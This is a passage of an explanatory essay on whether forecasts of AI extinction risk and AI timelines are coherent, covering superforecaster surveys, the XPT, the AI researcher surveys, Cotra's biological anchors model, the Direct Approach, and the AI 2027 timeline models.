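One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The same person gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from, for example, using their money, voting or moving freely, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happened. This event therefore accounts for 0.05 percentage points, half of the total risk. To stay consistent with these answers, the forecaster should cut the extinction forecast to about 0.05% if 2030 ends without the event.

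In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four such events. They estimated the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurred, and the form showed them the overall risk these numbers implied. The group's implied risk was 0.94%, compared with an average direct forecast of 0.25% in the main survey. Two people had raised their own forecasts in the meantime, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or the exercise itself, may have changed their minds.

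Those two changes could not have raised the average above about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probability of each combination and the risk within it separately, then multiplied the averages. The result doesn't generally equal the average of the individual forecasts.

The group's answers imply that its estimate of the risk should rise almost elevenfold if all four events happen, and fall to about a third of its current level if none do. Two of the events have a deadline of 2030 and the other two 2050. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would.

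Even a perfect result in 2030 would settle little of the uncertainty about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues estimated how much of a person's uncertainty each event would settle on average. Of the events due by 2030, the loss of access to money, voting or movement was the most informative, but it would settle only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty and 1.3% for a separate group of experts worried about AI. Most of the superforecasters' figure came from the one person described above, whose own figure was 25%.

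### Near-term accuracy and reciprocal scoring

Two other checks don't rely on coherence. The simpler one looks at a forecaster's record on questions that resolve soon. It can reveal a bias that a coherence check would miss, because it compares her answers with events rather than with each other. For example, if she is too optimistic about AI in general, her forecasts about AI for next year will probably be too optimistic.

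There is good evidence that forecasting skill persists from year to year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years across hundreds of questions. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average. Mellers and colleagues note that some of their later success may have come from working together in elite teams.

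Skill also seems to extend somewhat further into the future. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead.

But 400 days is only about a twentieth of 20 years. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions were generally about events between a month and a year away. Tetlock's comparison also implies that forecasters get worse as they look further ahead. He mentions a rule, which Kahneman had brought up, that about seven shuffles remove all the information from an ordered deck of cards. Beyond some distance, today's news may likewise be no help in predicting the future, and the best forecasters would then have no advantage. Nobody knows how far away that point is for politics or technology.

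Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answer, usually its median. That answer is available immediately, even if the question is about 2100. The argument for the method is that if the other group is trying to be accurate and the two can't communicate, the best way to predict its answer is to work out what the evidence supports. Researchers can test the method on questions that resolve soon by comparing people rewarded for matching another group with people rewarded for accuracy. Even if it works on those questions, it may not produce accurate forecasts decades ahead.

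The reward also depends on which group supplies the answer. In McCaslin and colleagues' surveys, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average, and the worried experts put it at about 17%. A forecaster who wanted the reward would give a number close to that of the group she had to match, almost regardless of her own view. She would lose money by using a strong argument that neither group knew about.

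Reciprocal scoring can give people a reason to think carefully about a distant question, but a high score shows only that they understand what other forecasters believe. A good near-term record is better evidence for a long-range forecast, especially if it comes from questions on the same subject, because it is based on actual outcomes.

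## Do forecasts of AI milestones agree with one another?

Published forecasts of AI milestones often differ by decades, but few of these differences clearly break the laws of probability. Many arise because the forecasts come from different people or answer questions that only seem to be about the same event. Before calling two forecasts incoherent, a checker has to know which law of probability connects them and whether the same people made both.

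### A lower probability for a later deadline

The clearest contradiction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts worked on long-range questions for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. In a closing survey, the institute asked them for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. It also asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, without mentioning AI. By the implication rule, the second probability can't be lower than the first.

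*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the medians. The last column shows how some of the same people had answered the 2100 question during the tournament.

| Group | By 2070, survey | By 2100, survey | By 2100, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% | 2.75% (34 people) |
| All experts | 16% | 10% | 16.9% (10 people) |
| AI experts only | 15% | 5% | 25% (5 people) |

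In the survey, all three groups gave a lower median probability for the 2100 deadline than for the 2070 one. This can't happen if the same people answer both questions and each of them is coherent. Each question was answered by 78 superforecasters and 58 experts. The tournament had fewer than 90 superforecasters and fewer than 90 experts, so at least 67 superforecasters and 27 experts must have answered both. People who answered only one question could have reversed the medians, but only if those who skipped the 2100 question gave unusually high forecasts for 2070, or those who skipped the 2070 question gave unusually low ones for 2100. It is much more likely that some people contradicted themselves.

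The medians don't show how many people did so. With 78 answers, the median is the average of the two middle ones, so 3.75% could be the midpoint between 2.5% and 5%. A few careless answers near the middle would be enough to produce the superforecasters' reversal. The experts' gap of six percentage points is harder to dismiss, and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, calls their views "even less coherent". If one person held the AI experts' two medians, a bettor could guarantee himself at least 0.10 by selling her a one-unit bet on growth by 2070 for 0.15 and buying one on growth by 2100 for 0.05. With two units staked in total, his sure profit is 0.05 per unit, about as much as he could make from the office-work forecaster.

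The answers are inconsistent even allowing for the difference in wording. If some people assumed that the growth by 2070 had to come from AI, they were judging a narrower event and should have given it an even lower probability. The phrase "transformative AI" may have suggested a concrete way for growth to explode, while people answering the 2100 question had to think of one themselves. Tversky and Kahneman's analysts made a similar mistake when an imagined invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely. Or people may have ignored the definition and answered about transformative AI as they understood the term.

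The experts' reversal also depends on which of their answers one uses. During the tournament, ten of them gave a median of 16.9% for the 2100 question, slightly above the 16% that the larger group later gave for 2070. The experts' 10% may have been a hasty answer, because the survey, unlike the tournament, didn't reward good forecasts or have people discuss them in teams. The superforecasters' answers to the 2100 question hardly changed, and their reversal remains whichever answer one uses.

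### Looser comparisons in the same survey

The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median probability for AGI by 2070 was 13%. During the tournament, some of them had answered a different question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and their median probability was about 21%.

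One person could hold both views if she gave at least an 8% chance to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 without AI meeting the survey's definition by 2070, perhaps because she expects him to use a looser definition. Someone who held both of the experts' median forecasts, 45.5% and 25%, would have to give the same combination at least a 20.5% chance, which is harder to defend. But at most 31 superforecasters and 14 experts answered the Bostrom question, while 78 and 59 answered the other, so these medians can't prove that anyone was incoherent.

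About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain gaps this large. However, "agree" isn't a probability, and someone who puts the chance of AGI by then at 40% might choose it just to show that they take the idea seriously.

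### Every task or every occupation

An October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows a much larger disagreement. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked when two milestones would become feasible. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means machines can do the same for every occupation.

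An occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If so, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) implies full automation of labor (FAOL), and FAOL can't come later than HLMI. But the researchers' combined forecasts put FAOL much later.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap may not mean that any researcher contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues assigned most questions at random to only some of the participants. Of the 2,778 participants, 1,714 answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, few enough that the two groups may not have overlapped at all. But random assignment should make groups of this size very similar, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The way the researchers were asked must therefore have affected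 their answers.

The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the dates suggest because the FAOL forecast rises so slowly. Between 2037 and 2116 it gains only about half a percentage point a year, so a small change in probability can move the date by decades. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% date moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI. Linear interpolation between the FAOL figures in the table gives FAOL a probability of about 15% by 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. The gap is still 35 percentage points, even though the two events look nearly identical.

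Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so HLMI's 50% is a conditional probability and the overall chance could be lower. But this condition can't easily explain the whole gap. If HLMI implies FAOL, and FAOL has a 15% chance by 2047, the chance that science avoids major disruption is at most 30%, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The surveyed researchers would have to think major disruption at least 70% likely. Even if FAOL's chance were 25%, they would have to think disruption at least 50% likely.

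The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, people estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. In Tversky and Koehler's support theory, these questions unpack the obstacles to full automation, which should make it seem further away. Someone asked about "every task" without these earlier questions may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones.

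Some researchers may also believe that an occupation involves more than its tasks. A manager, for instance, has to decide which tasks are worth doing and take responsibility for the results. On that view, HLMI could arrive before FAOL, although few people would expect the remaining work to take another seven decades.

A third estimate comes from survey questions about how far researchers' own areas of AI had moved toward human-level ability since they entered them. Extending those rates of progress gives a median of 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This does little to support the HLMI date, however, because the estimate covers a typical area, while both milestones require machines to master everything, including the areas where progress is slowest.

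### Asking for years or for probabilities

The same survey also shows inconsistent forecasts for a single milestone. Grace and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of the participants fixed years and asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each year. They gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely.

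The two versions of the question measure the same beliefs. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years should answer "17 years" when asked how long a 50% chance will take, and "50%" when asked how likely HLMI is within 17 years. But the answers given in years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, while the answers given as probabilities put it at 34. Both versions defined HLMI the same way, so the difference can't come from what people thought the milestone meant. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers, which separately point to about 2040 and 2057.

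This shows that the 2047 forecast depends on how AI researchers were asked. Again, it doesn't prove that any particular person was incoherent, since each participant saw only one version.

Grace and colleagues checked individuals' answers for one kind of contradiction, a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one. About 200 participants made this mistake on at least one question, as some did in the XPT survey. The researchers treated these answers, about 3% of all answers to the milestone questions, as errors and removed them. Removing them keeps this contradiction out of the published forecasts, but it can't correct an effect of question wording that influences everyone.

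Wording can have far larger effects on very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. When researchers asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

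### Probabilities or shares of a vote

A coherence check is meaningful only if the numbers are probabilities, and people can disagree about whether they are. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI forecasts. One question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the moderate scenario, it can work as a collaborator and handle projects lasting several days. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at most kinds of work.

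The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of panelists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. It first described the average answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances experts gave those scenarios. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of a vote isn't a probability. A candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote, for example, doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of victory.

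Suppose one forecaster is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, and that exactly 23% of panelists will call it rapid. A second expects a unanimous panel, with a 23% chance that everyone calls it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 23%, so an answer of 23% doesn't show which belief a forecaster holds. The first may be certain that most panelists will choose another scenario, while the second gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning the vote. The second might instead answer 0%, the most likely share.

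Checking whether the three answers add up to 100% wouldn't reveal the problem, because vote shares add up to 100% just as probabilities do.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Like related methods, the approach scores forecasts against what a group of people later say, so organizers can reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. Murphy agreed that the report should have said "best matching" when it described the scenarios. The average share can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the scenario, but only if forecasters reported averages, and that isn't quite the probability that the scenario happens. By December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

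Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already assumes a great deal of progress, which left people who expected less with no suitable option. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and added that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people disagree that much about what a scenario describes, they can give it different probabilities without disagreeing about the future of AI.

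### Economic growth in three scenarios

A later survey lets us compare each person's component judgments with their overall forecast. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the US economy overall and under similar slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and gave a probability for each scenario. This time the question asked how likely each scenario was to be the panel's most common choice, so the answers are clearly probabilities, though still of a panel's verdict.

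The table compares the median forecasts of annual output growth. The implied forecast is the average of the three scenario medians, weighted by each group's average probabilities.

| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
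| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

The economists' and superforecasters' implied forecasts match their direct ones almost exactly. The AI experts' implied forecast for the 2040s is 0.7 percentage points above their direct one, but this doesn't prove that they were incoherent. The law of total probability applies to averages, and these forecasts are medians. Someone who sees an 80% chance of growth near 2% and a 20% chance of growth near 10% has a median close to 2% but an average of 3.6%. Many AI experts thought very fast growth was possible in the rapid scenario, which would produce a gap in this direction. Combining a group's medians can also create a gap.

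The comparison also explains how economists could give, on average, a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expect growth to stay at about 2.5%, close to its recent rate. They expected even rapid progress to add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030, and in their written comments they often cited slow adoption as the reason. The first growth period also ends at the start of 2030, almost a year before the date that defines the scenarios. The agreement in the table doesn't rule out errors in economists' conditional forecasts, which could make their growth forecasts wrong.

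### What the researchers excluded

Karger and colleagues ran their own checks on each person's answers. One compared the direct forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, but it flagged a person only if the two differed by more than five times the direct forecast. Someone with a direct forecast of 2.5% would be flagged only if the weighted average was above 15%, and no average could be low enough to be flagged. This check can catch a misplaced decimal point but very little incoherence.

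A stricter check required the direct forecast to lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. This rule holds for medians as well as averages, but it is easy to satisfy because it does not use the person's probabilities for the scenarios.

The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, inviting them to make changes but telling them to keep any forecast they believed. They then removed the forecasts that still failed the stricter check. For growth up to 2030, this removed the forecasts of 11 of the 159 experts and superforecasters (7%) and 106 of the 401 members of the public (26%). The public may have understood the rule less well, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers hadn't invited the public to correct their mistakes.

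The revisions and exclusions had little effect on the medians. Economists' direct forecasts stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The largest changes in the growth forecasts were half a percentage point, for superforecasters and the public in the rapid scenario for 2050. The survey's main results therefore don't depend on people who broke this rule. This is little evidence that the results are accurate, because a bias that most respondents share would remain after the exclusions.

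Some of the other checks, which were unrelated to the laws of probability, flagged people whose forecasts didn't rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one, and people who expected AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of participants. The researchers used these flags to catch typing errors and didn't exclude anyone because of them. But an economist who is told that nearly everyone else disagrees may revise a coherent, carefully considered forecast, so agreement among respondents is weaker evidence after such a message than before it.

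### A coherent timeline that looks odd

Some forecasts pass every coherence check and still seem strange. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of when developers could afford the computing power to train transformative AI. Hadshar notes that Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Cotra's new timeline put the chance of such AI arriving at about 10% up to 2026, 5% from 2026 to 2030, and 20% from 2030 to 2036.

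The total is 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. It never falls, so it satisfies the rule that the XPT medians broke. But the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, assuming it hasn't already, looks odd. It is about 3% until 2026, 1.4% from then until 2030, and 4.4% from then until 2036. It is hard to see why the chance would be lower for four years and then triple, especially when developers would have more computing power each year.

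A forecaster could have a reason to think a milestone is less likely in the late 2020s than before or after. She might think there is a small chance that existing methods are almost good enough, in which case success should come quickly. Otherwise, developers will need far more computing power, which they won't have until the 2030s. If nothing has happened by 2026, the first possibility becomes much less likely, so success should be unlikely for the next few years.

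Rounding could also explain the dip. If Cotra rounded her totals to the nearest five percentage points, her unrounded estimates might have been 7.5% by 2026 and 17.5% by 2030. With 35% by 2036, the yearly chance would rise from about 2.3% to 2.8% and then 3.9%.

If she meant the original figures exactly, then once 2026 began without transformative AI, she should have put the chance of its arriving by 2030 at 5/90, or about 5.6%, unless other news had changed her mind.

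## What do component estimates imply about AI timelines, and how have they fared?

Forecasters' estimates of spending, hardware and algorithms have sometimes implied much earlier dates for transformative AI than the same forecasters gave when asked directly. Several of those estimates can now be checked against what happened, and most were too low. Correcting them makes the implied dates even earlier.

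### From computing power to a date

Cotra's biological anchors model compares the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI with the amount developers can afford. The affordable amount grows as companies spend more, hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Multiplying the yearly growth factors for these three trends gives the yearly growth in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms.

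If the largest training run today has effective compute C, transformative AI needs R, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log(R/C) / log(g).

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of Cotra's model. Suppose transformative AI would need a trillion times as many operations, or 10³⁵, with 2020 algorithms. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042, if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but in only 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

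Nobody knows how much computation the training would require, so Cotra used a range of possible values with a probability for each. She based them on biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of a human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. If a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough, the model gives a 40% chance that developers can afford the training by the year they can afford that many operations. With Cotra's own inputs, the model gave a 46% chance that they could afford it by 2050.

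The Direct Approach, a 2023 model from the research group Epoch AI, does a similar calculation. It differs mainly in estimating the requirement from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computation used to train AI systems and their performance.

### What the superforecasters' inputs imply

Participants in the XPT forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment, the price of computing hardware and the efficiency of training on an image-recognition task. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

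| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

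The superforecasters were more cautious than Cotra about everything except algorithms. Some of the difference comes from the questions. For example, the XPT question was about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay a half to a third as much. The spending forecasts, which imply that the largest training run of 2050 will cost only about $300 million, are harder to explain this way. Epoch modeled spending as starting at $60 million in 2023 and growing by 34% to 91% a year. Even the lowest rate would take it past $300 million within six years.

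Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, did the same exercise with Epoch's model.

| Model and inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Direct Approach, XPT experts' inputs | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| Direct Approach, Epoch's inputs | 70% | 76% | 80% |

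When the XPT's closing survey asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median answer was 3.75% and the experts' was 16%. The superforecasters' implied forecast is 9 times their direct one under Cotra's model and 14 times under Epoch's Direct Approach. The survey respondents weren't exactly the same people who supplied the models' inputs, but when Hadshar used only the inputs of people who did both, the Direct Approach still gave the superforecasters about 54%.

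### Explaining the gap

Even a gap this large doesn't show that the forecasts were incoherent, because the XPT had no question about how much computation transformative AI would require. Hadshar took that input from Cotra and Epoch. A superforecaster who thinks the requirement is far higher than they do can coherently combine her other inputs with a forecast of 3.75%. Some participants probably were incoherent, though, since the survey's median probability for 2100 was lower than the one for 2070.

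The other inputs also leave the result very uncertain. The superforecasters' starting figures imply a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. If their growth rates for spending and hardware continue to 2070, that rises to about 2.6 × 10³⁰. But their forecasts for algorithms stopped at 2030, and nobody asked them whether they expected algorithms to stop improving then or keep improving at the same rate. Effective compute in 2070 would be about 3.5 × 10³¹ operations by 2024 standards if algorithms stopped improving, and about 1.2 × 10³⁹, more than 30 million times as much, if they kept improving at the same rate.

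Hadshar thinks the participants would very likely reject the models' assumptions. To be consistent with their own forecasts, they would have to reject them firmly. If someone directly forecasts 3.75% and accepts that the Direct Approach would give 53% if it were sound, then by the law of total probability they can give it at most a 7% chance of being sound, because 0.07 × 0.53 is about 0.037. For Cotra's model, the limit is about 11%. Such doubt was defensible in 2022, when many people questioned whether more computation would keep producing more capable AI, but it is harder to defend now because progress since 2020 has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten.

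Different definitions also explain part of the gap. Both models are about whether developers can train a sufficiently capable system, and someone can expect such a system without expecting the growth of more than 15% in a year that the survey's definition required. The superforecasters' median forecast for AGI by 2070, a question that didn't require such growth, was 13%. That is 3.5 times their figure for explosive growth, but the Direct Approach's 53% is 4 times higher still. The experts put AGI at 25%, between their direct forecast of 16% and the model's 65%.

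So the definition accounts for about half of the superforecasters' gap, measured as a ratio, and less of the experts'. Doubts about the models could explain the rest without the forecasts being incoherent. Testing this would have required asking each XPT participant how much computation AGI would need and how likely AGI would be once developers could afford that much.

### How the inputs have fared

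The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 had cost roughly $40 million to $50 million to train in 2022, while the XPT was still running. The price of computation also fell faster than they expected. By 2023, Epoch's estimate of operations per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90% range and closer to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's estimate of a $1 billion training run for 2025 still looked high in 2023, and she had already become more doubtful about it.

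The largest error in Cotra's model was its estimate of algorithmic progress. John Crox's 2025 report card, which Astral Codex Ten draws on, compared Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model. Both forecasters were close on spending growth and hardware prices. They expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3.0. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected.

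In the example of a trillionfold gap, correcting all the inputs brings the date forward by about ten years, and correcting the algorithms input alone brings it forward by eight and a half. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimated date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had said that algorithms were the part of the model she had studied least. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because she reasoned that researchers make faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Her argument was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where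 researchers have already made most of the simple improvements.

The XPT's inputs have the same weakness. The superforecasters' answers imply that algorithms get about 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and the experts' imply 1.4 to 1.7. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms for AI in general get about six times as efficient each year, twice Epoch's figure. But the XPT asked only about image recognition, so its participants may have been roughly right about the question they answered. The mistake would then be using their answers to estimate progress in AI generally. A coherence check can't catch this mistake, because the numbers may not contradict each other.

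Newer evidence suggests that algorithms still matter more than most of these models assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable in the world, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most a thousand times GPT-3's total, or growth of about 3.2 times a year over six years. The company's largest models may have used more.

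### Errors in the same direction

Nobody can score the superforecasters' direct forecast for 2070 yet, but their direct forecasts of nearer milestones have also been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small amount.

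The superforecasters' component estimates and their direct forecasts therefore both seem biased toward slow progress. Replacing their component estimates with Epoch's raises the Direct Approach's probability for 2070 from 53% to 76%, which is even further from their direct forecast of 3.75%. A forecaster who had lowered her component estimates until the model matched her direct forecast would have made her forecasts more coherent but her component estimates worse.

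This evidence is stronger against their 13% for AGI than against their 3.75% for explosive growth. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and they were right. AI can improve much faster than superforecasters expect while the economy grows about as they expect, at least for a few years.

Cotra's component and direct forecasts, by contrast, agreed. Her model gave a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and her overall median was 2050. She had presumably relied on the model, so the agreement was weak evidence. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, and according to Astral Codex Ten, even dates in the 2040s are late. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

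Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified one reason for this overconfidence. The model used single numbers for the rates for hardware prices and algorithms when it should have used ranges. Suppose a forecaster thinks effective compute is equally likely to grow 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. In the trillionfold example, she would give about equal chances to 2042 and 2032, but if she used only the 3.6-fold rate, she would be certain of 2042.

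### A timeline that hardly depends on its starting point

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The project supported it with models of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One model extrapolated METR's measurements of AI time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour.

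The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. In one version, every doubling took the same time. In the other, which received about 40% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula for the accelerating version. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

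4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whether the AI starts with 15-minute tasks or nanosecond tasks. The table shows how long each version takes to reach the thresholds that two of the project's forecasters chose, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Starting time horizon | Threshold | Steady doubling | Accelerating doubling |
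|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the accelerating version, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the AI's arrival by only eight months. The full simulation, which also modeled AI speeding up its own development, behaved similarly. titotal credits a Reddit user with lowering the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and finding that the median arrival date was still 2035.

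The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With 5%, the limit would be 90 months, and with 15% it would be 30 months. The 10% was a guess, but the original model included no uncertainty about it.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepted several of titotal's points and offered a $500 reward for them. After titotal showed that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it implied slower growth, if anything, they agreed to stop using it as an argument for acceleration. They still thought acceleration was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that forecasters have to estimate important effects even without data on them, and that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of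 2027 would still be more than 10% without built-in acceleration.

Their argument about very long tasks is reasonable. An AI that can plan and correct its own work might handle a project of any length, so an infinite time horizon isn't absurd in itself. But the argument doesn't justify this particular curve or explain why the forecast should depend so little on what AI can do today. Each run of the simulation followed correctly from its inputs, and the results formed a proper probability distribution, so a coherence check would have found nothing wrong.

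### Revising the model

In December 2025 the project released a successor, the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Most of the change came from different modelling, not from news about AI. Over the next three months, unusually fast AI progress moved the forecast earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The change in the model's structure had shifted the date by more than twice as much as that quarter's progress did.

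A later update in 2026 extrapolated three quantities to predict when the automated coder would arrive: time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three gave nearly the same date. He saw this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results.

Because he guessed the inputs first, the agreement is more informative than if he had adjusted them to fit. But one person chose all the inputs, and all three extrapolations use the same model of how computation and algorithms will grow. If each date has a typical error of two years and the errors are independent, the average of the three has an error of about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of about 1.9 years, hardly better than using one method. Lifland chose some of his inputs after looking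 at the results of a simplified version, so they offer less reassurance.

The project's forecasters also turned out to have been answering different questions. Some had estimated when AI milestones would actually happen, while others had estimated when they would happen if nothing, such as government intervention, slowed development. All of them now assume no such slowdown. Without an explicit condition, two forecasters could give the same date despite disagreeing about the technology, or give different dates only because they disagreed about politics.

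### When modellers disagree with their own models

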